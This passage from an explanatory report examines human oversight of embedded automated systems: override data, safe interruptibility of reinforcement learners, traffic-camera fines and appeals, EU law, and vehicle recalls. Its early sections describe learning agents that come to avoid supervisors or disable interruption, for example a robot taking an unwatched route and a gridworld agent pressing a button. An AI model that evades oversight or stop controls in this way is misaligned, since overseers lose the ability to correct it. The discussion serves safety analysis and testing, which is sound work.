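Drivers' overrides aren't always right, though. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases of automatic braking, 950 are false alarms and 50 are for a real obstacle. Drivers press the accelerator in 90 percent of the false alarms and, by mistake, in 10 percent of the real cases. If the maker labels every overridden case as false, it gets 860 labels, of which 855, or more than 99 percent, are correct. But the five wrong labels cover a tenth of the real obstacles, and the retrained model may stop braking for similar ones. Somebody has to check the recordings before the maker retrains the model on them.

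A component that learns from rewards can also learn to avoid supervision if it loses reward when somebody stops it, as *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for arriving. On the short route, a supervisor stops it half the time, so that route is worth 5 points on average. The robot loses 2 points for taking a longer route, but the supervisor can't see it there, so that route is worth 8. The robot will learn to take the longer route. If the supervisor was stopping it for driving too close to people, this is an improvement when the longer route is empty. The robot earns the same points when the longer route is just as crowded, but then it has only learned to avoid supervision.

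*Parenting* (2019) tested a remedy in a small simulated grid. One square had a 50 percent chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the trial, and a button removed that square. An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal quickly will learn to press the button. The researchers instead trained an agent on a supervisor's preferences between clips of its behaviour, and the supervisor never preferred a clip in which it avoided interruption. After 50 such comparisons, the agent never chose the button in 100 trials. The result supports the idea that the training signal matters more than having an off switch, but a test in a grid with one button provides little evidence of how often a car or factory robot would learn to avoid its supervisor.

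### Learners that interruptions do not bias

In 2016, the AI researchers Orseau and Armstrong worked out when a learner can be interrupted without learning to avoid or seek interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would earn the most reward if nobody interrupted it again.

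Whether a learner meets this definition depends on how it values its next step. Suppose that continuing from a certain position is worth 10 points and stopping is worth 0, and that a supervisor forces a stop half the time. Q-learning, a common method, uses the value of the best available next action:

**value of an action = immediate reward + discount × value of the best next action**

Suppose a position leads to 10 points when the supervisor doesn't step in and 0 when the supervisor does. Q-learning values the position at 10 however often the supervisor steps in, so it has no reason to avoid it. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually followed. If the supervisor steps in half the time, Sarsa values the position at 5 and learns to avoid it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that Sarsa and policy gradients, another widely used family of methods, are not safely interruptible,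 although a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

The result holds only if the learner keeps exploring enough to try its options. It also must not be interrupted every time, or it would never learn the value of continuing. The probability that it obeys an interruption may approach 1 over time, but must do so slowly enough for learning to keep up. The guarantee covers only long-run behavior, so it doesn't limit what a device does in its first month.

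The argument works if the software records an interruption as an action, "stop", that the learner could have replaced with a better one. If the software records that the trial ended with no further reward, even Q-learning will average in the loss and value the position at 5 points. *Enter the Matrix* mentions switching learning off while somebody holds the stop button. This keeps the loss out of the data, but if the robot was heading for a person, it also removes the evidence that it should not have been.

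Safe interruptibility conflicts to some extent with learning from overrides. A learner whose training ignores interruptions won't learn to avoid its supervisor, but it won't learn from the supervisor's objections either. For embedded components, a reasonable compromise is to keep overrides out of any automatic reward and have engineers review them as possible signs of error before training the next version.

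### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer can look for these problems on a test bench or in a simulator without knowing how the component works inside.

To test what happens in a sustained conflict, the reviewer holds a manual input against the automatic function for at least a minute and records the movement of every actuator, including those the person isn't controlling. In the Nagoya crash, the elevators followed the first officer's input while the stabiliser moved the other way. The function should either disconnect with a clear signal or stay limited enough for the person to overcome it. For a lane-keeping system, the force needed to override it at the wheel should stay below the UN limit of 50 newtons throughout the test.

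To test whether the function re-engages after an override, the reviewer feeds in a constant false sensor reading, counters the function, then lets go and waits for longer than any timer in the software. The reviewer should repeat this many times, undoing only part of the function's action each time. KNKT found that Boeing had not adequately assessed repeated activations. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully undo each one, and a test based on that assumption would have missed the danger. In a car, the same test would show whether automatic braking starts again when the driver eases off the accelerator.

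**What happens at release?** The reviewer maintains an error during manual control, hands control back and measures the jump and the overshoot. Manual control has to last as long as it would in a real override. In the valve example, one minute would store only 1 percentage point, which nobody would notice. The reviewer should also test the transfer from the machine to the person, because the machine can hand over control in a state that the person can't manage, as the A300 did.

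If a component learns, the reviewer should repeat these tests after each retraining and add two comparisons. The first is to run the old and new versions in a simulator with human corrections blocked, which shows whether the new version has come to depend on those corrections. The second is to run the new version with the supervisor's stop control enabled and then disabled, which shows whether it behaves differently when somebody can stop it.

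## Contesting a decision after the fact

An override only helps someone who has a control within reach. When a roadside camera mistakes a driver's wallet for a phone, the driver has no control to use and usually learns of the decision from a letter. The driver can then only contest it, which means finding out that a model was involved, obtaining the record, reaching someone with the power to reverse the decision, getting a remedy and having the error reported to the maker.

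Cameras used to detect phone use by drivers and unfastened seat belts are a good case to study because auditors in two Australian states have published figures on what happens between the photograph and the fine. They are also an easy case because they leave a picture that anyone can check, which a car that brakes for a shadow may not do.

### From photograph to fine

The camera photographs the inside of every passing car and a model picks out the images that may show an offence, but people make the decision. In Queensland, an employee of the camera's vendor checks each flagged image, and two people at the state revenue office review those the vendor passes on. The figures below come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) and the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), with some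 percentages calculated from them.

| | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model examined | 208.4 million assessments | 31.4 million vehicles |
| Sent to human reviewers | 2.7 million (1.3%) | About 4.6 million (14.7%) |
| Sent on to the authority that decides | 137,000 | About 220,000 |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 188,493 |
| Share of flags that led to a fine | 4.2% | 4.1% |
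| Fines withdrawn later | Included in the fines, number not given | Not given |

The shares sent to reviewers aren't comparable between the two states, because Queensland can count a phone check and a seat-belt check of the same photograph as two assessments. But in both states, about 96 percent of the model's flags led to no further action. A low threshold misses fewer offences, and reviewers can discard the flags that aren't offences, so this rate doesn't mean the model failed.

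The accuracy of the fines depends mostly on the reviewers. Suppose the 4.4 million flagged images in Victoria that did not lead to a fine were all harmless, and a reviewer wrongly confirms 2 percent of harmless images. A single reviewer would then produce about 89,000 wrong fines. If two reviewers had to agree and their errors were independent, they would produce about 1,800. In practice, both will sometimes make the same mistake, for example when a dark wallet held near the ear looks like a phone.

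Victoria has several such layers. According to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, one employee of the vendor, Jenoptik, makes a first check and a team leader confirms that the camera session was valid. Two employees then examine the image independently, and a team leader settles any disagreement. Doubtful images go to the police, and only the police can issue a fine. The auditors concluded that this process works as intended.

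In a pilot of AI cameras in Athens, police reviewers rejected about 1,300 flags for phones, seat belts and similar offences and approved 400, according to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026). These figures come from leaked data. The software had mistaken dark objects for phones, misread drivers who were vaping or changing gear, flagged empty seats for seat-belt violations, and failed to detect belts against dark shirts. Police also rejected 3,800 speeding cases, but only because Greek law doesn't yet provide for fines based on average speed.

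### Making the appeal

A driver who receives a fine at least knows that somebody made a decision. The letter may not mention a model, so the driver should ask the issuing authority whether software selected the image. People affected by other embedded components often get no notice.

The driver should then ask for every image at full resolution, the time and place, the camera's certificate, the software version and the reviewers' decisions. Some of these records may not exist. Victoria's transport-camera department approved a software change in March 2024 but kept no record of what happened to it after May, so it could not be sure which version its cameras were running. It resolved the uncertainty only with a new version in December 2025.

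The picture matters more to the driver than the model's version, because if the picture shows a wallet, the driver doesn't need to know why the model reported a phone. But a still image leaves out what happened before and after. According to WhichCar, some Western Australian drivers said a passenger's belt had slipped off for an instant while the passenger reached for something. A statement from the passenger, a dashcam recording or a medical certificate can provide the missing context.

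Victoria's rules require images of people who did nothing wrong to be deleted within 24 hours if the model rejects them, or within 30 days if a person rejects them later. Images needed for monitoring can be kept for up to six months. These limits protect millions of drivers but make it harder to measure the model's mistakes. The department broke the six-month limit while checking the model's accuracy. Keeping a count of each type of mistake, without the images, would protect drivers and still allow the mistakes to be measured.

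Next, the appeal has to reach somebody who can cancel the fine. The vendor's staff can reject an image before the police or the revenue office makes a decision, but they can't reverse that decision afterward. In Queensland and Victoria, the driver can go to court. Victoria's police carry the cost and risk of those proceedings, which gives them a reason to be careful. In Western Australia, an official reassesses the image when a driver requests a review (WhichCar). The driver should ask for somebody who took no part in the first decision, because people tend to confirm their own judgement.

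A full remedy includes cancelling the fine, refunding any payment and removing the penalty points. Drivers should find out before paying whether payment ends their right to object. In Canberra, the authorities discovered that the legal document authorising their cameras covered phones but not seat belts, which cast doubt on around 13,000 fines. About 6,500 drivers had already paid. The agency considers those cases "settled" and has left the penalty points in force. It argues that the mistake affects whether a court could admit the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct.

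It is fair to distinguish between paid and unpaid fines, but doing so leaves people who trusted the system worse off than those who waited. A critic quoted in *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026) made the same complaint about Western Australia, where the state withdrew some drivers' fines after others had paid identical ones. If an authority finds a fault that affects a whole group of fines, it should review all of them, including those already paid.

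The last step is to report the error to the vendor. Queensland's transport department audits the model's results every week, meets the vendor every quarter and passes on comments from the revenue office. Victoria's police and Jenoptik hold joint meetings about unclear images. Successful appeals should be discussed at these meetings too, since each one decided on the image reveals a mistake that the model and every reviewer missed. The driver can help by asking for the reason for the cancellation in writing.

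### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

Western Australia issued more than 53,000 seat-belt fines in the cameras' first six months. Bunch's *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reports that drivers appealed 3,381 of them, and the state cancelled about 60 percent of those. The police minister pointed out that the state had withdrawn less than 4 percent of all fines, and said the vast majority were accurate.

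They may be, but the figures can't establish it. If *a* is the share of fines that drivers contest, *q* the share of contested fines that are wrong, and *u* the share of uncontested fines that are wrong, then

**Share of all fines that are wrong = *aq* + (1 − *a*)*u***

Here *a* is 6.4 percent. If every cancelled fine was wrong, *q* is about 61 percent. Nobody has measured *u*.

| Uncontested fines that are wrong | All fines that are wrong |
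|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 22.6% |

All three rows are consistent with the minister's figure. The true value of *u* is probably well below 61 percent, because drivers who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal. But an innocent driver may still pay the fine, which averaged about A$550, if they expect an appeal to take time away from work or don't remember what a passenger was doing.

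Cancelled fines aren't a reliable measure of the model's mistakes either. The state waived some because the driver had received several on the same day for the same offence. Later, police began dropping cases because they couldn't prove that drivers knew their passengers weren't wearing seatbelts properly. By then the state had issued more than 81,000 fines and overturned about 5,700, or 7 percent. The higher share may reflect this legal difficulty rather than a worse model.

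Greek authorities made a similar argument to the minister's. They confirmed 2,453 fines, received 420 objections and accepted 52, mostly for medical emergencies, and they cited the low acceptance rate as evidence of reliability. But a 12 percent acceptance rate could mean that the fines were sound or that the officials were hard to persuade. Western Australia's 60 percent could likewise mean that many decisions were wrong or that the officials were easy to persuade.

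The clearest warning comes from Canberra, where courts upheld all 20 seat-belt fines that drivers contested, but a legal flaw affected about 13,000 fines. The agency discovered the flaw months after the cameras had started operating.

A random sample would answer the question much better. An authority could draw 1,000 uncontested fines at random and have new reviewers examine them without knowing the first decision. If they found 20 wrong, the error rate among uncontested fines would be about 2 percent, give or take 0.9 percentage points. The review would take a few days' work. To estimate how many offences the model missed, the authority would also need to sample the images that the model rejected, before they are deleted.

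### The EU AI Act

European drivers might expect help from the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 86 applies when a high-risk system's output led to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand that the organisation that used the system explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 26 also requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about them.

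These rights are of little use yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Leaseurope (2026), an association of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The Act's general application date did not change (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026), but the right to an explanation depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

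A fined driver may not have the right even then, because Article 86 covers only uses listed in the Act's third annex. The entry on law enforcement includes software that assesses how reliable evidence is, or how likely a person is to offend. A camera that detects phones does neither, and it doesn't identify people by their faces, so it seems to fall outside the list.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to cars and other products that EU vehicle-approval law already covers, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements include human oversight but not the right to an explanation, so the owner of a car that brakes for shadows can't use Article 86 to find out why. The owner can still ask for some of the car's data and complain to the vehicle regulator.

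### Claiming compensation for an injury

A person injured by a device has better prospects under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It works through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, and covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Cars often stay in use for well over ten years, so most of those on European roads will remain under the old rules for a long time.

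The new directive defines software, including AI, as a product, which settles an old dispute. The maker of a component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole device.

Suppose a car sold in 2027 brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge, and the motorist behind runs into it and breaks a wrist. The motorist has no contract with the car's maker but can still claim compensation from it. The motorist must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a dashcam recording of an empty road and reports from other owners of the same model. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It may also require the maker to present the evidence in a form people can understand, which matters if it consists of raw sensor logs.

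The court must presume that the car was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The motorist shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- The motorist shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Claimants also get help if they have seen the evidence but still can't prove the case because the technology is too complex. If they show that a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, is likely, the court must presume it. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

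This is a large improvement for someone facing a model that nobody can question. The motorist only has to show that the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect, not whether the camera, the model or the threshold was at fault. But if the car discarded its images, the motorist has to rely on the dashcam and argue that braking hard on an empty road is an obvious malfunction.

Makers also stay liable after the sale for software they control. This includes defects that an update introduced and defects that persist because the maker failed to provide an update needed for safety. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The maker's liability normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly.

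The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself or purely financial loss, so a driver who is wrongly fined can't claim compensation under it.

### When a court presumes that the computer was right

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (UK Government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). This presumption replaced section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which had required proof that the computer was operating properly (Computer Weekly).

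A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The side relying on the evidence must then prove that the software was working correctly, according to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI (2025)). But the prosecution or the software's maker usually holds the evidence of a fault. In the Post Office scandal, courts relied on the accounting system Horizon's reports of missing money to convict people who ran local post offices, and the defendants could not prove that Horizon was wrong. Probable Futures, an academic project, argues from this case that the prosecution and the developers should have to prove that a system is reliable.

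The presumption has a further weakness when applied to trained models. A classifier that mistakes 2 percent of wallets for phones is performing just as it did in its makers' tests, so a court could find that it was working correctly even when the contested decision was one of its errors. Probable Futures makes a related point, that prosecutors should acknowledge the errors of probabilistic technology as important evidence for the defence.

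The government asked for views on reform until April 2025 and appears not to have published a response, so the presumption still stands. The ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. A phone-detection camera produces both, because it records a photograph and its software generates a flag. A prosecutor who relies on the photograph and a human reviewer doesn't need the flag, so the reform might change little for these cameras. It would matter much more if the only evidence were a model's estimate, such as how many seconds a driver looked away from the road.

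The UK Government also warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could delay cases, including those about sexual offences, which often depend on digital evidence. The volume of images gives some reason for caution, since one camera trial in the West Midlands captured almost 19,000 images of apparent offences in two weeks, according to the West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning*. But identical frozen models have the same error rates, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove reliability again for each image. A published test of each software version, under conditions like those on the road, would serve for every case in which a camera used that version.

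### Devices designed for dispute

Laws mostly help after a device is in use, but designers can plan for disputes from the start. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) explores this with a car that a person drives around a city while its cameras collect images for AI. The researchers made a video, not a working car, to show how people could challenge such a system. They then used it in interviews with 17 civil servants who work with AI in a large city in north-western Europe.

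The interviews revealed three obstacles. The people who take part in consultations may not represent the people the system affects. Channels for disputing AI need to connect with the city's existing democratic procedures, or objections may have no effect. Cities also need more staff and expertise to develop and run AI responsibly. Because Alfrink and colleagues interviewed officials, the study is good evidence of the obstacles inside a city administration but weaker evidence of what residents would want.

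The same group had earlier consulted citizens as well as experts, in *Tensions in Transparent Urban AI* (2022). They built a prototype electric car charging point that explained its automated charging decisions. The experts hoped that openness would lead people to accept the system. The citizens found the information a burden and mostly didn't care about the AI. They also questioned what the information was for, because they had no means of control.

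This is a useful warning about laws that offer little more than an explanation. A driver who returns to a half-charged car would rather have a button for charging at full speed than an explanation for the slow charge. Similarly, a fined driver gains more from an official who can cancel the fine than from an account of how the model reads images. An explanation is useful when it helps the person get the decision overturned, for example by revealing that the camera had reported a belt missing from an empty seat.

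### Appeals are slow, and some harm is permanent

Appeals can come too late to prevent harm. One Western Australian driver received more than A$2,000 in fines and 20 penalty points, and fought them for four months with a livelihood at stake (Net FM). A refund doesn't replace the wages a driver loses along with a licence. Authorities can reduce this harm by suspending the penalty until they decide the appeal.

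They can't do the same for a physical injury. The motorist with the broken wrist may receive money, but no court can reverse the braking. The objection is right that appeals are no substitute for overrides, fallbacks and testing in a device that can hurt people. Appeals are still useful there because an injured person needs compensation, and a disclosure order may reveal records that neither the driver nor the regulator had seen.

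Slow appeals also harm people who haven't appealed. Western Australia issued about 290 seat-belt fines a day in the first six months. If engineers hear of a fault only after a four-month appeal succeeds, the cameras will have produced about 35,000 more fines in the meantime, some with the same mistake. The authority can avoid most of this delay by sending objections to the maker as they arrive. If ten drivers in a week object that a dark shirt hid the strap, engineers can check the ten images right away, before anyone rules on the fines.

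## Getting a correction onto devices in use

A device keeps making the same mistake until a correction reaches it, even if engineers found the cause long ago. In mid-2018, Nissan had new software for cars that braked by mistake at railway crossings. Two years later, more than a third of the cars still didn't have it, based on the figures in Nissan's *Response to PE19-010* (2020). The delay depends on which remedy engineers choose, who has to approve it, and whether owners install it.

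### Four remedies

The fastest remedy is to disable the function. If the device has a data connection, its maker can do this within hours by changing a setting, as Tesla did with automatic emergency braking (AEB) in October 2021. Disabling the function stops false activations whatever their cause, so engineers don't need a diagnosis first, but it also removes the protection. Suppose 100,000 cars would have 50 rear-end crashes a month without AEB and 20 with it, and AEB brakes wrongly 1,000 times a month. Switching it off for six months prevents 6,000 false activations but allows 180 extra crashes. That is worthwhile only if more than 3 percent of the false activations would have caused an equally serious crash.

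Restricting a function preserves more of its benefit than disabling it. Nissan's system, for example, limits its braking force above 25 miles per hour. A restriction works only if the device can detect when it should apply. A car can measure its own speed, but if it could reliably recognise a harmless shadow, it wouldn't need a restriction on braking for shadows.

Changing a threshold takes longer, because engineers have to replay recorded drives to see what the new value does. It also doesn't make the model better at telling a shadow from a lorry. Suppose a higher braking threshold cuts false activations from 1,000 to 300 a month but raises missed emergencies from two to six. That is 700 fewer false activations and four more missed emergencies. If each missed emergency ends in a collision, the change reduces harm only if more than one in 175 of the avoided false activations would have caused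 a comparable collision.

Retraining can reduce both kinds of error. Engineers collect recordings of the situations the model gets wrong, label them with the correct answers and train a new version. They then have to repeat all the tests, because retraining on bridges may change how the model responds to cyclists. The new version also has to fit on the chip already in the device.

Replacing the sensor is the slowest fix, and it requires parts, labour and a workshop visit for every device. It is the only lasting fix when the sensor does not record the detail the model needs.

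| Remedy | What it can repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disable or restrict | False activations, whatever their cause | Lost protection |
| Change the threshold | A badly chosen balance between the two kinds of error | More errors of the other kind |
| Retrain the model | Situations that the sensor records but the model misreads | New data, full retesting and possible new errors |
| Replace the sensor | Missing or poor measurements | Parts, labour and a long wait |

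A maker can use several of these in turn, for example by restricting a function this week and retraining the model over the next six months. This is often the best plan for a dangerous fault, as long as the maker doesn't treat the restriction as the final fix.

### Where the time goes

To correct a device in use, the maker confirms the fault, develops a remedy, tests it, gets any required approval, distributes it and has it installed. Hyundai's 2026 recall filing with NHTSA gives dates for most of these steps.

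| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation and reproduce the braking | 11 January to 19 June 2025 | 159 |
| Analyse the cause and prepare new software | 19 June 2025 to 12 February 2026 | 238 |
| Test the software and decide on a recall | 12 February to 11 May 2026 | 88 |
| File the recall and notify owners | 11 May to 17 July 2026 | 67 |

Hyundai planned to send the owners' letters 552 days after it opened its investigation, and installation could take many more months. It needed five months to reproduce the needless braking in one of its own test cars. It then collected data from cars wirelessly, analysed the software with the camera's supplier and ran two weeks of track tests before it had a prototype to try.

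US deadlines covered only the last of these four periods. Once a manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to notify the regulator, according to *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It must then write to owners within 60 days of filing. Hyundai took all the time allowed for both steps. It decided on Monday 11 May, filed the following Monday and scheduled the letters for 60 days after that. No such deadline applied to the 485 days before the decision. Lawmakers could set a deadline that runs from when a company first reproduces a fault, but companies might then try less hard to reproduce faults.

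Hyundai began installing the new software in new cars at its plant in Ulsan, South Korea, on 12 March 2026 and at its Alabama plant on 2 April, while letters to existing owners were not due until mid-July. Some of this gap is reasonable, since Hyundai was still evaluating the tuning in early April and had not yet agreed on a plan with the regulator. But someone who had bought a Tucson in February spent those months with the old software, which Hyundai had already stopped installing in new cars.

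For other devices, a different stage may take the longest. A plant that allows software changes only during its annual shutdown will wait an average of six months to install a finished correction. A mobile-phone operator can update its own base stations remotely and doesn't need to persuade thousands of owners to install the correction.

### Nissan, Honda and Hyundai

Three US cases of false braking began with similar complaints and led to very different responses. The figures in the table come from the regulator's files as of the dates shown.

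| | Nissan Rogue | Honda Insight and Passport | Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | September 2019 | January 2025 | May 2026 |
| Cars | 553,860 | 295,125 | 421,078 |
| Reports of false braking | 843 | 475 | 376 |
| Reports per 1,000 cars | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Reported crashes | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Response by then | Voluntary service campaign | No remedy | Safety recall |

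Nissan had a correction early but was slow to offer it widely. Its engineers found that the braking happened at particular places, such as certain railway crossings and low overhead structures, and used their features to improve how the system recognises targets. Nissan first told dealers about the corrected software in a technical bulletin in early June 2018, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Petition for Defect Investigation of Nissan Rogue Emergency Braking* (2019). Such a bulletin tells dealers how to handle a customer's complaint, so an owner who doesn't complain may never get the repair. In January 2019, Nissan was still advising concerned owners to make an appointment so a dealer could check whether the bulletin applied to their car.

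The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked the regulator to investigate in March 2019. It objected that the update was available only during the basic warranty and that Nissan was presenting a possible safety problem as a performance improvement. In late August, Nissan extended the offer to all owners of the affected 2017 and 2018 cars through a campaign, announced to dealers in Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019). Two weeks later, the regulator granted the petition and opened an evaluation, NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019), which also covered whether the campaign was adequate.

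The campaign reached far more cars than the bulletin did. By June 2020, dealers had repaired roughly 19,000 cars under the bulletin and reprogrammed about 35,000 on Nissan's instructions. The campaign had reached about 291,000 customers, or 56 percent of those it covered, in less than ten months. Nissan reported, from its own data, that complaints fell significantly among updated cars.

Nissan argued that a recall was unnecessary because the braking was usually short, the brake lights warned following traffic and the driver could override it. It had inspected 11 cars after alleged collisions and found that AEB could have played a part in only four. These are fair points about the size of the risk, but they don't justify waiting more than a year to offer every owner a finished correction, especially since an override usually comes too late to prevent most of the slowing. The problem also extended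 beyond the first two model years. By March 2021, a later version of the same bulletin, Nissan's *False Activation of AEB, FEB, or FCW* (2021), applied to Rogues up to model year 2020.

Honda's case shows how a dispute about whether there is a fault can delay every later stage of a correction. The regulator opened a first evaluation on 7 March 2024, covering an estimated 250,712 cars (NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024)). On 17 January 2025, it began an engineering analysis and added the 2023 Passport. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records Honda's view that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits well enough. Many owners reported that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or called it normal. If the maker regards the behaviour as normal, it sees nothing to correct, so after ten months the case was still at the first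 of the six stages. The file lists three injury incidents in its table but two in its text.

The Hondas had slightly more reports per car than the Nissans and nearly twice as many as the Hyundais. These rates are rough, because the cars had been on the road for different lengths of time and not everyone reports a problem. Even so, the number of complaints clearly didn't determine the response. The regulator did influence Hyundai's response, since the company had proposed a service campaign before deciding on a recall.

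### Which cars get the update

Most recalls require a workshop visit, and federal law doesn't oblige owners to make one. In major manufacturers' recalls from 2018 to 2022, 62.1 percent of cars had been repaired by the fifth quarter of reporting, about 15 months after the remedy became available, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

| Recalls of light vehicles | Share repaired |
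|---|---|
| Oldest car up to 3 years old | 84% |
| Oldest car 4 to 9 years old | 63% |
| Oldest car 10 years or older | 34% |
| Remedy available within 60 days | About 80% |
| Remedy available only after a year | About 50% |

(The regulator's own table has the second and third of these figures the other way round. That must be a mistake, because it gives cars of ten years and older a rate of 66.2 percent for 2022, while none of the individual model years in that group exceeded 62.5 percent.)

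Age matters because new cars return to the dealer for servicing and warranty repairs, while older cars change hands and go to independent garages. The difference between quick and slow remedies is harder to interpret. Owners may lose interest when they get a letter about a fault that nobody can fix yet, but remedies also tend to be slower when a recall needs scarce parts or involves old cars. The huge Takata airbag recall did both. In the regulator's statistical model, delay was still important after accounting for the car's age and manufacturer, so a faster remedy probably does help.

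Many owners never see the recall letter. One manufacturer found that around 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notifications, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). In older recalls, the owner or the owner's address changes each year for up to 30 percent of the unrepaired cars. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed requiring electronic notices as well as letters. A message on the car's screen might work better still, because it would reach whoever is driving, even if the manufacturer has no record of them.

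Over-the-air updates remove most of these obstacles. Regulators told GAO that recalls fixed this way have very high completion rates because owners have so little to do, but neither they nor GAO gave a figure. At the time, such recalls were a small but growing share of all recalls. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026) charts the number of over-the-air recalls for each manufacturer from 2021 to 2025, but the chart doesn't show how many of the cars installed the update. An owner may still have to accept the update, and a car in an underground garage without reception may not receive it for weeks.

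Hyundai's remedy takes a technician 0.3 hours, but owners must book an appointment, drive to a dealer and wait. GAO found that convenience and how dangerous owners think the fault is were among the main influences on whether they have a recall repaired. Makers can do a lot about both. In the Takata recall, they contacted owners at least monthly and offered loan cars, towing and repairs at home. They eventually repaired almost 80 percent of the cars, many of them old. That effort followed deaths and orders from the regulator, so few makers are likely to repeat it for a fault that sometimes makes a car brake at a bridge.

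Completion rates for individual recalls range from zero to 100 percent in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, which covers recalls after two years of reporting. NHTSA warns against using these rates to compare manufacturers, because parts shortages and the age of the vehicles affect the results. It also can't verify the numbers that manufacturers supply.

### What the delay adds up to

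Suppose a braking model in 100,000 cars intervenes wrongly 0.01 times per car per month. That is 1,000 wrong interventions a month, or 6,000 if the maker needs six months to produce a correction.

The errors continue after the release. If half of the cars that still need the update get it at the end of each month, the cars make 1,000 errors in the first month after release, 500 in the second, 250 in the third and so on, which adds up to 2,000 more errors.

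This assumes that every car is eventually updated. If 30 percent never are, those cars keep making 300 errors a month. After 20 months, they have made another 6,000 errors, as many as the whole fleet made before the correction existed. The next table covers the fleet for the ten years after release. It assumes that the other 70 percent are updated at the same pace as before and that no cars are scrapped.

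| Share never updated | Errors before release | Errors in the ten years after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 15% | 6,000 | 19,700 | 25,700 |
| 30% | 6,000 | 37,400 | 43,400 |

Finishing the correction two months sooner would prevent 2,000 errors, while halving the share of cars that never get it, from 30 to 15 percent, would prevent 17,700. A maker with a limited budget may therefore prevent more errors by getting the correction to more owners than by finishing it sooner, although a quick remedy also seems to lead more owners to get it. The advantage is smaller in practice because old cars are scrapped. If the cars without the update are scrapped at an even rate over the ten years, their errors fall by half.

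These cars account for most of the average correction time in the expected-harm formula, so a maker that counts only the time up to the day of release will badly underestimate the harm.

### Approval of vehicle software in Europe

A carmaker in Europe can't always send out new braking software as soon as it is ready. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires the maker to have a software update management system, which is a set of documented procedures for identifying every software version, working out which vehicles a new version suits and judging whether it affects safety. The authorities audit the procedures and issue a certificate that lasts up to three years. The EU has applied the regulation to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

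For each update, the maker has to determine whether the change affects a system with type approval, the official confirmation that a model of car meets the rules. A change to when automatic braking starts may well affect such a system. If an approved system is affected, the maker has to ask the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. Otherwise, the maker records its reasons and releases the update. The changes that matter most to safety therefore take longest to approve. This delay is useful when the new software might be worse, but it also keeps dangerous old software in use for longer.

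The regulation also requires the maker to explain, before an over-the-air update, what the update is for, how long it will take and which functions won't work in the meantime. The car must have enough power to finish the installation. If installing the update while the car is moving could be unsafe, the maker has to ensure that nobody can drive the car until the installation is finished. But the regulation doesn't require a maker to correct a fault by any particular date, or an owner to accept the correction.

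The US has no comparable approval before release. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator reviews the remedy as part of a recall. This should be faster, but Hyundai still took a year and a half to get its fix to owners. Most of the delay came from reproducing the fault and developing the software. A European-style approval might have added only a few weeks or months.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

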